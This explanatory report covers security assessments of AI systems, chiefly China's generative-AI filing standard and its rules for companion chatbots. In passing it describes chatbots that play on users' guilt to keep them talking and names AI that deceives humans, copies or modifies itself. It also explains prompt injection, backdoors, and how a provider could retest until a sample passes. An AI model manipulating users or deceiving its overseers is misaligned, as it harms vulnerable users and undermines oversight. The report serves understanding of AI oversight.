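# Security Assessments for High-Risk AI Systems: Who Assesses, Against What Criteria, and With What Evidence

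## What is assessed, by whom, and on what evidence

In a security assessment of an AI system, an assessor checks against stated criteria whether the system resists attack and avoids a set of listed harms, then records the result in a report. China requires an assessment before a company offers certain AI services to the public. The European Union's AI Act imposes a comparable duty, and the United States federal government has designed a voluntary arrangement for the most capable models. The provider is the company that develops the system or offers it under its own name; American laws on advanced models usually say "developer".

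Much of the vocabulary of assessment comes from the checking of manufactured goods. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. This is harder to apply to AI because requirements are harder to state for a chatbot than for a kettle, and the chatbot keeps changing after release.

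### Security and safety

Engineers distinguish security from safety by whether the harm is intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm under uncertain conditions, and security as resilience against deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a network. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental corruption from noise on the line. An attacker who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

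A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive safely in normal conditions, but a hacker may still be able to take it over remotely. A medical system may protect its data well but harm patients through biased results.

However, a security failure can cause a safety failure, as when a hijacked car crashes. In prompt injection, an attacker gets around a language model's safeguards by putting instructions in the text it reads, and the model may then give a user dangerous advice. A safety flaw can also create a security risk, since an attacker can exploit a model that accepts its input too readily. Lin and colleagues point out that the remedies can conflict too, because openness about how a system works helps people correct it but may also show attackers where it is weak.

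The public suffers much the same harm whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice on its own or because an attacker tricked it, which is the practical reason for assessing both together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors of leading AI companies to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models and data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

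The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called a duty in China's draft rules for companion chatbots a "security assessment", while *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, called the same duty in the final rules a "safety assessment". A translators' note on CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an English version of a Chinese national standard, describes the standard's purpose as improving both safety and security.

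An assessment's name is a poor guide to what it covers. Most of what the companion-chatbot security assessment covers is not security in the engineering sense. It includes training data and protective measures, but also the handling of users in crisis, the age profile of users, safeguards for minors and elderly people, and complaint handling.

### Three routes to high-risk status

Lawmakers seldom put the heaviest duties on every AI system. They single some out by use, by reach or by capability.

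Hiring is the standard example of a high-risk use. The EU's AI Act lists software for recruiting and selecting job applicants as high-risk, so a fairly simple program that ranks CVs can qualify. A provider that builds for one purpose can tell before launch whether the duties apply. Classifying systems by use works less well for general-purpose models, which have no single use and underlie many products. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

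Reach means the number of people a fault could affect. Under the Chinese companion rules, in force since July 15, 2026, a provider must assess its service before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins. Users are easy to count, but user numbers don't measure how likely the service is to fail, and nobody knows them until the service is in use.

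The capability route depends on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, providers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence, so the label alone does not impose any obligations on a provider.

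Capability is an awkward legal test because someone must examine a model to find out whether it needs examining. Legislators often use the amount of computation used in training instead, which the provider can calculate in advance. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it tracks risk more directly. They call a general-purpose system "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best.

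### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC classifies assessors by their relation to the product. A first party provides it, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. Regulators are classed as second parties because they represent the users they protect. In debates about AI, the more common division is between self-assessment, third-party assessment and government review.

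In a self-assessment, the provider knows the system better than anyone and has the staff and access to study it. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, credits internal work with catching risks early and leaving records for later scrutiny. But the provider lacks distance from the product and wants to ship it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together until failure seems unthinkable.

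A third-party assessor is outside the provider's organisation and often has specialist skill, but it usually depends on the provider for information and for its fee. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its teaching slides that such a body has no interest in the sale of the product but does have a financial interest in the assessment. To judge independence, Bogen suggests asking whether the provider controls which systems the assessor sees, what the assessor may ask, and what becomes public, which is more useful than checking the name on the contract.

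The supply of outside assessors is also a problem. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance (checking AI systems and reporting on their trustworthiness), but outside assessors made up a relatively small part of that market. The quality of the assurance sold was unclear, firms had trouble finding people with both the technical and legal skills, and clients withheld information for commercial reasons. Not all outside work checks the provider's claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessors who mainly provide expertise or extra staff during a busy period of testing.

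Government reviewers have powers that no contractor has. China's internet regulator can order a companion-chatbot provider to carry out an assessment it skipped, and can inspect its premises. An intelligence agency can test for dangers that it would never describe to a private firm. But governments are often short of technical staff, and Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on them alone for expertise, capacity and speed. They also report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, and that the developers then addressed them. Reviewers who are independent of the provider can still be shaped by policy goals. The American order, for example, aims to promote both AI innovation and security.

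The same regime can use more than one of these assessors. Under the Chinese companion rules, the provider writes the assessment and provincial officials review the reports on paper once a year, so the officials start with only what the provider chose to include.

### Assessment, evaluation, audit and certification

People use these words loosely, and Bogen warns that this makes them lose their meaning. To see how they differ, suppose a provider states that its chatbot refuses 95 out of 100 requests for help writing malicious software.

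- Sending the chatbot a hundred such requests and counting the refusals is an evaluation, which measures some property of a system or of the company that runs it.
- Checking whether the provider really ran that test and got 95 is verification. "Assessment", as Brundage and colleagues use the word, covers evaluation, verification or both.
- In an audit, a qualified party works systematically through records, technology and claims, in order to assure others that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.
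- Certification is a statement by a third party that the product meets the requirements. When the provider makes the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration.

Accreditation attests that the certifying body is itself competent and impartial. None of these statements is a legal guarantee.

Someone has to set the threshold that determines whether a score of 95 is a pass, preferably before the test, as Bogen recommends. An audit in the ISO/IEC sense also depends on set requirements, because it determines how far a product or process meets them. For the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for such an audit. Two competent auditors can therefore apply different standards to the same company.

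Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, raises a similar difficulty. Bogen wants a broad mix of testers with few constraints when the aim is to discover harms that nobody foresaw. A few specialists following a fixed protocol may be better for testing whether one safeguard works. If a report mentions only "red-teaming", readers can't tell which of these took place.

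### From a company's word to its logs

Evidence differs in how much the assessor must take on trust. The weakest kind is the provider's own statement, such as a signed assurance that it trained a model in a certain way. The statement puts the provider on record, which may matter later in court, but an assessor who relies on it has not verified the claim.

The next type of evidence is documents, such as safety policies, organisation charts, descriptions of safeguards, and records of who approved a release. An assessor can check them for contradictions and omissions, but what staff do on the day of a launch may differ greatly from the written procedure.

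An assessor can learn something about the system's behaviour from the provider's own test results, but the provider could run many tests and hand over only the favourable results. The assessor can guard against this by repeating a sample of the tests.

Tests that the assessor designs and runs remove that dependence. The assessor commonly works through the same kind of interface as a customer, sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing inside the model. Specialists call this black-box access. Such testing can reveal dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, but it can miss abilities that take elaborate prompting to uncover, so finding nothing in three weeks does not show that the model has no dangerous abilities. Test design is another weak point. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult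 to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends to measure.

The strongest evidence comes from inside the provider and includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), versions with the safeguards switched off, logs of training and testing, incident reports, and interviews with staff. Testing a version without safeguards shows an assessor how bad the worst case might be if the safeguards failed. Interviews and decision records show whether people follow the written procedure. Brundage and colleagues base their scale of audit assurance levels largely on how much an auditor can check beyond what the provider says. Deep access risks leaks of trade secrets or of the model itself, which partly explains why outsiders so seldom get it.

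Each kind of evidence covers different facts, so strong evidence of one kind cannot always replace weaker evidence of another. For example, a complete set of logs does not show how a model responds to a new attack, and even extensive prompting does not show who at the company has the authority to stop a release.

### Why an assessment goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks". Providers update their models and also change the standing instructions, filters, memory and tools around them. A chatbot that could only write text poses a different risk once it can send email or run code, even if the underlying model is unchanged.

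Attackers also adapt. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which a provider fixes one weakness and the fix opens another. As use spreads, the system reaches younger users or people with purposes the assessor never considered.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary used in the older field of product testing, surveillance is the systematic repetition of assessment to keep an earlier statement of conformity valid. Four kinds of event can trigger a renewal.

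The assessor returns **after a fixed period**. Brundage and colleagues suggest once or twice a year for matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance. A fixed schedule is hard to evade, but a model may change many times between assessments.

**A change**, such as a new model, feature or tool, prompts a reassessment, but it is hard to decide how large the change must be. The threshold is a "substantial modification" in EU law and new technology that causes major changes in the Chinese companion rules. There is no consensus on a threshold for frontier models. The provider is also usually the first to know about a change, and may be the only one who knows.

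The companion rules set exact numbers of users. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* describes an earlier Chinese duty for internet services that leaves more room for argument. It refers instead to a marked increase in users that greatly changes a service's power to sway opinion or mobilise people.

Under the same earlier duty, a provider must reassess after **an incident** in which unlawful or harmful material spreads in a way that exposes weak safeguards. This trigger responds to evidence of failure, but usually after the harm has happened.

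Officials may also be able to require an assessment without waiting for the provider to recognise one of these events. The final companion rules require a provider to carry out an assessment whenever internet regulators at provincial level or above notify it that one is necessary, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

### Six questions for every regime

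Laws on AI assessment differ in vocabulary and in legal force. Six questions make them comparable:

1. Who assesses: the provider, a third-party assessor, a government reviewer, or some combination?
2. Against what criteria, and who wrote them?
3. On what evidence, and how much of it comes from the provider?
4. What happens on failure? The answer may be a blocked launch, a fine, an order to fix the fault, or nothing.
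5. What does the public get to see?
6. What triggers renewal, and who has to notice that it is due?

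## China: filing a generative AI service before launch

A company must usually assess a chatbot's security and file the result with the government before opening the chatbot to the public in mainland China. This duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and six other central bodies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on August 15 of that year, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an early analysis from the law firm Han Kun (Xie and Zhao 2023).

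### Which services must file

Article 17 of the measures covers generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply the phrase to much more than news sites and social networks. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that the full procedure generally applied to every public-facing product, including ordinary chatbots and image generators. Some industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had also included products meant only for businesses.

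Under Article 2, the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model, study it and use it internally without filing anything. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, also from Han Kun, report that the drafters added this exclusion after public comments on an earlier text, and that it greatly reduced the burden on research. As a result, even a very capable model needs no assessment under these rules while it stays inside the company that built it.

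A company that offers AI to the public must either file or register. Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), explain that a company must generally file if it trained the model itself or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers under its own name. If its app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company registers the app with the local cyberspace office instead. Many companies assume the model maker's filing covers them, but Zhu and Lü describe local inspectors rejecting that argument.

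Registration is much less demanding. Applicants do not have to submit a security assessment report, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a Guangzhou city government guide to the procedures. A popular app can therefore reach the public relying on another company's assessment of the underlying model, made before anyone had designed the app.

### From self-assessment to filing number

A company in Guangzhou that has built a chatbot on its own model would typically start with the algorithm filing, an older procedure that dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Bit Wise's sources called this step largely a formality. The company then notifies the provincial cyberspace office, collects a form and begins its assessment.

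A company can do the assessment itself or hire a third-party assessor. This choice appears in TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces the document in English. TC260-003 required an in-house report to have the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part. The national standard that followed in 2025 has no rule on signatures, though it lists third-party evaluation institutions among its intended users.

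The company next sends the provincial office a package of documents, which, according to the Guangzhou guide, includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also provides access to its programming interface and two kinds of test account. One has the company's additional moderation layer and the other doesn't, so officials can compare what the public would see with what the model produces without that layer.

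Provincial officials review the documents and run a technical safety test. If they are not satisfied, they tell the company what to change, and it revises its documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once satisfied, they pass the file to the central Cyberspace Administration, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A service that passes gets a filing number, while one that fails the central review has to start the filing again.

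The authorities have published nothing about what they test. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all agreed that controlling content was the top priority. Some lawyers said the Cyberspace Administration had outsourced the tests to outside agencies, which they could not identify. Accounts differed on whether every provincial office ran tests or some only forwarded the papers, and the Guangzhou guide answers that question only for Guangdong. Elsewhere, a provider may know the pass marks in the standard but not how officials will check them.

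Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasts two accounts. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observation that many firms now only had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou steps support Sheehan's account of filing, since a provider receives its filing number only after two rounds of review. Zhang's description better fits the registration of apps.

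Filings are rarely rejected outright. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again, and that some may repeat this process for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate. The evidence companies submit is not made public either. Users see the model's name and filing number, which the provider must display prominently or on the product's details page.

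App stores can also put pressure on providers. Xie and Zhao report that, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator cited permits required by an earlier set of rules.

### How long it takes, and how many have filed

Beijing's government announced in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city's average is somewhat relevant nationally because Beijing accounts for about a quarter of all filings. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 325 filed services in the city by October 28. Filing may take longer elsewhere. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a filing and two to three months for a registration.

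Part of Beijing's saving comes from help before the formal review. The city's cyberspace office has set up four service stations that explain the rules, check draft documents and offer free safety testing, according to Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026). The office also plans to let the stations handle some registrations, with spot checks and a yearly review of their work. Small companies gain most. But the office that reviews applicants also coaches them and counts completed registrations when it appraises the stations, so it has some reason to want applicants to succeed.

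The number of filings has grown quickly. The table's figures for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), those for April 2026 from Zhu and Lü, and those for October 2026 from the Cyberspace Administration's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

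| Up to | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings averaged about 30 a month in the first four months of 2026 and about 63 a month in the next six. The increase coincided with a national campaign against abuses in AI apps. In April, the Cyberspace Administration made failure to file or register one of the campaign's first targets. Zhu and Lü report that officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase, although that total covers every kind of violation. The campaign probably pushed some late companies into filing, and faster processing may also have helped, but the counts don't show how much each contributed.

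### The standard behind the assessment

The criteria are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it.

Providers follow it because of its place in the filing procedure. According to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, and under its scope clause regulators can use it as a reference. A company that works through it produces the keyword list, labelling rules and test questions that the provincial office collects. A company could assess its chatbot some other way, but it would then have to persuade two levels of officials that its method was as good. Many large companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud,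 Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, also know the text well because they helped draft it, alongside universities and government institutes. CSET's editors doubt how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, each with its own minimum number of test questions and keywords.

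| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | at least 50 | at least 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | at least 50 | at least 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | at least 20 | no minimum |
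| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | at least 20 | no minimum |
| Failings in specialised services | 2 | seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | at least 20 | no minimum |

Before collecting training data from a source such as a website, the provider samples its content. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", which covers the first four groups of risks, the provider must not collect from that source. The provider checks the content again after collecting it. After the provider filters the data, people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be free of such content. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data of each type, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass.

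The software check is easier to pass than its higher pass mark suggests. Providers commonly filter training data with keywords and classification models (programs that sort content into categories), and the standard names the same tools for the check afterwards. The check will therefore find little that the filter hasn't already removed, even if the filter missed a lot. The check by human readers is more independent.

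**Test questions.** The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every type of output. It draws at least 1,000 at random and has people judge the answers, then tests at least 1,000 with software. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all the listed risks. The provider must score the model's original output, before any other processing, so a filter that catches bad answers does not improve the score.

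**Refusals.** A chatbot could score well by declining to discuss anything sensitive, so the standard calls for two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The tests check only whether the model answers, so an inaccurate reply would still count as an answer.

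**Keywords.** The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500, and the provider chooses the rest. The provider must update the library at least once a week and the question banks at least once a month. If it follows this schedule, the copies in the filing package are out of date within weeks.

Short summaries of these rules can mislead. Tech Jacks Solutions lists "2,000+ questions" under content testing, but that is the size of the question bank, and a provider can meet the standard by testing the model on half of it. CSET's introduction describes procedures to keep copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission, but the clause itself requires only that the provider not infringe other people's lawful rights. Older descriptions may give the limits from TC260-003, which suspended users after three prohibited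 inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider set its own limits.

The 5% limit on bad data and the 90% mark for answers are in the body of the standard. The 96% and 98% marks for training data, the refusal rates and the sizes of the banks appear only in an appendix of assessment methods, which the Chinese original labels as informative. Most of these figures were in the main text of TC260-003, so a provider now has more room than in 2024 to argue for a different but sound method, at least on paper.

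The standard is less strict about resistance to attack than about content. It requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs, audit their code and look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. But the assessor checks these points mainly by looking for policies, technical plans and logs. No clause requires anyone to attack the system and measure how often the attack succeeds, so almost all the numerical tests concern safety rather than resistance to attack.

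### What 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 can show

A sample can only estimate whether a service meets the 90% mark. If reviewers accept 900 of 1,000 answers, the standard error, a measure of how far such a result varies by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 1.9 points, so the data are consistent with a true acceptance rate from about 88% to 92%.

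Turned round, the same arithmetic gives the chance that a service passes one test of 1,000 questions:

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of reaching 900 |
|---|---|
| 88% | about 3% |
| 89% | about 17% |
| 90% | about 53% |
| 91% | about 88% |
| 92% | about 99% |

A service exactly at the required level fails the test nearly half the time, so a careful provider will aim for 92% or more. A service two points below the required level will usually fail if it is tested only once, but the standard sets no limit on attempts. A provider whose true rate is 89% could draw four fresh samples, with roughly an even chance of passing at least once, and then report only the passing result. Officials can check for this by running their own test. A larger sample would also help. The training-data check uses 4,000 items, so a 96% result has a margin of error of only about 0.6 points. The refusal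 tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions, which gives a 95% result a margin of about 2.5 points.

These margins cover only the sampling error from drawing questions from a given bank, and leave out the larger uncertainty about which questions the bank contains. The provider writes the bank, and a model that gives acceptable answers to 92% of easy questions may do so for only 60% of hard ones, with both results statistically sound. A 90% score also doesn't mean that one in ten everyday conversations goes wrong, since most users never ask the kind of questions in a test bank.

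The pass mark is also an average across all 31 risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on harm to people's physical or mental health, and a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those. A chatbot could answer all ten dangerously and lose only one percentage point. Each failure counts the same, whether it is a crude regional stereotype or advice that could kill someone. A separate pass mark for each risk would expose a weakness in any one of them, but it would require many more questions, because even a perfect score on ten questions is weak evidence of safety.

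### Political content and dangerous capabilities

Critics most often say that the criteria reflect the government's concern with political speech more than the danger of the technology. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers from the 2023 measures that Beijing's top priority is keeping control of information, and finds that providers have lighter pre-launch duties for other risks.

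The standard's numerical requirements partly support this. The eight risks under "socialist core values" together require at least 400 test questions and 1,600 keywords. None of the 31 risks mentions helping with biological or chemical weapons, writing malicious software, or a model deceiving the people in charge of it. Some dangerous answers would still count as failures under broad headings such as national security, terrorism or harm to health. But a provider could fill those headings with questions about slogans, without testing whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent.

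TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of generative AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks. The May 2024 draft of the national standard, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), omitted the passage, and so did the final text. The omission changed little in practice, because no provider could fail an assessment on that passage, but the filing criteria no longer name these risks anywhere.

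TC260-003 is aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion, so its emphasis on the content they show the public is to be expected. CSET's introduction to its translation of the standard notes that algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement are widely recognised risks outside China too, while the guidelines on Chinese politics and history are peculiar to a tightly censored internet. The "socialist core values" group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which many providers elsewhere try to block.

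Bit Wise offers a different defence, of the procedure more than the list. Chinese officials already get access to a model before launch and can hold it back. If they became worried about weapons or loss of control, they could add tests for those risks without building a new institution. This is plausible, but such tests require specialists, and methods quite unlike a bank of questions about prohibited content, and there is no public sign that the reviewers have them.

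In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. The framework is voluntary, and a company can obtain a filing number without using it.

### When a filed model changes

Article 17 requires providers to complete formalities when they modify or cancel a filing, and the standard requires them to have a system for repeating their in-house assessment after "important" updates. An assessor checks that a record exists for each such update. The standard does not define "important", so the provider judges whether its own update needs a new assessment. Unlike the rules for companion chatbots, the standard also does not set a number of users that triggers a new assessment.

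More than 1,100 services were already on the public list at the start of September 2026. Over the next two months, the Cyberspace Administration recorded one changed filing, in a notice that does not give the reason. AI companies revise their models far more often than that, so most revisions probably leave the entry unchanged. Officials may still know about some of these revisions, because Bit Wise found signs that the regulator and providers stay in contact after launch.

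Zhu and Lü advise that a company altering someone else's filed model usually leaves the original filing in place if it only writes new instructions for the model, connects it to a document library or changes the format of its answers. Substantial further training may produce a new model that needs its own filing, but no published rule sets how much training that takes. They suggest considering whether the model's weights have changed, whether it can do materially different things, who controls it and who is responsible for its output.

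Providers cannot simply replace every copy of a model that runs on users' phones. Three of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 used such models. The standard requires their providers to send security fixes and new keyword lists when the phone is online, and to remind users repeatedly if they have gone a long time without installing a major update. A user who ignores the reminders may still be running the old model.

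## China: repeat assessments for companion chatbots

In China, a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or relative must meet a second set of rules in addition to the filing procedure. Its provider must assess it at launch and again as it changes and grows, and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office each time. The Interim Measures on human-like ("anthropomorphic") AI interaction services impose these duties. The Cyberspace Administration issued the measures on April 10, 2026, together with the central bodies for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation, and they took effect on July 15.

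### What counts as a companion

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as these involve no such interaction. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft had neither this exclusion nor the word "ongoing", so it could have covered many ordinary assistants.

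It is still hard to tell which services the rules cover. In *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the test is whether the emotional interaction persists. A work tool that quietly gains an emotional memory and gradually becomes a companion would break the rules. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, pointed out to Song and Wen that people differ over what "emotional" means. A provider therefore has to interpret a vague term before it knows whether it owes an assessment.

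Officials worried mainly about dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Song and Wen describe a 2025 case in which a companion app kept sending sexual content to a child who had given their age as ten. Privacy is another concern, because people tell a trusted companion things they would tell nobody else. Xin Yanyan, a governance researcher interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), says some chatbots play on users' guilt to stop them leaving a conversation. Under the measures, a service must stop promptly when the user asks to leave.

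### From the draft to the final text

Between December and April the drafters relaxed several duties, tightened the rules for minors and added fines.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; a guardian's consent for other companion services under age 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Safety warnings and guidance; the ban is gone |
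| A user who announces a suicide attempt | A person takes over the conversation | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for any user conversation | Separate consent only for conversation data that is sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The change to crisis handling affects cost, because a service with many users would have needed trained staff at all hours to take over conversations, whereas software can message an emergency contact. The change also means that a person in danger may never reach a human at the company.

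### What triggers a new report

Article 22 of the final text, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires an assessment and a report in five situations:

- The provider launches a companion service or adds a related function.
- New technology or a new application causes a major change in the service.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- A security risk may affect national security, the public interest or similar interests.
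- The national regulator and other departments specify some further situation.

All five triggers come from the draft, but the fourth is now narrower. In the draft, it also covered risks to the rights of individuals and organisations, and a lack of safety measures. Harm to a single user may no longer trigger an assessment unless officials read "public interest" broadly. But the final text added a power for officials to demand an assessment by notice, which they can use in such a case.

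Han Kun (2025), commenting on the draft, found launches and user numbers easy to judge but thought it debatable what counts as a "major change" or a threat to national security. Both remain debatable under the final wording. The measures also do not define an active user or specify whether a general assistant with a companion feature should count all its users or only those who use the feature. They set no deadline for the report and do not require official approval before launch. Latham & Watkins read the duty as requiring companies to finish the assessment before launch, which is the safer course for a company that needs an app store listing.

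### What goes into the report

**Distress.** The provider must describe how it recognises users in extreme states and how it responds and intervenes. The underlying duty has two levels. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must produce calming words and encourage them to seek help. If there are clear signs of self-harm, another threat to life or a major financial loss, the provider must help the user and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. It therefore has to ask for contact details at registration.

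**Minors and elderly people.** The report covers the safeguards for both groups. For minors, these include a way to identify young users who have not disclosed their age, and a special mode that lets guardians receive alerts, block characters and limit spending.

The report must cover how the provider handles training data. Conversations with a companion are likely to contain sensitive information, such as details of a user's health, and the provider needs separate consent before training a model on that information. A written policy is weak evidence of compliance. An assessor would have to trace a sample of conversations from users who refused consent and check that none of the conversations reached the training set.

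Providers must show a prominent reminder when they notice signs of excessive dependence, and another after every two hours of continuous use. But the assessment has no separate heading for dependence, the harm that prompted the rules, and covers it only under general headings on safety measures and on how long people use the service. The draft rules would have covered it directly, because they required providers to assess their compliance with nearly every duty in the text.

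The remaining headings include fixing serious problems that the provider or officials have found. No heading has a pass mark like those in the filing standard, so a provider need not show that its chatbot recognises a minimum share of crises. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Guo that work on supporting standards was a next step (*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026). Until those standards exist, each provider chooses how many test conversations to use and how hard to make them.

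The first report will also contain little evidence, because on launch day a new service has no complaints, usage records or known age profile. The provider can only describe its plans. In a later report, it can compare those plans with what users did, which is a good reason to require a second assessment even if the provider has changed nothing.

### The yearly review and the app stores

In their yearly paper review, provincial officials also check the facts in the reports and must set a deadline for any provider that has not carried out an assessment as required. The draft would also have included audits in the review. The measures set no date for reading a new report, so a service that launches just after one review could run for most of a year before officials study its assessment.

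The fines are small for a large company. A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one, carries a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. Officials can also stop the service, which is a much greater threat than the fines. They can suspend new registrations too, which quickly hurts a growing app.

Article 25 also requires app stores to verify the assessment and filing status of any companion app, without waiting for the yearly review, and to refuse, flag, suspend or remove one that breaks the rules. This duty is almost unchanged from the draft. It gives small developers a strong reason to complete the assessment and filing, since an app that no store will carry has few other ways to reach phone users.

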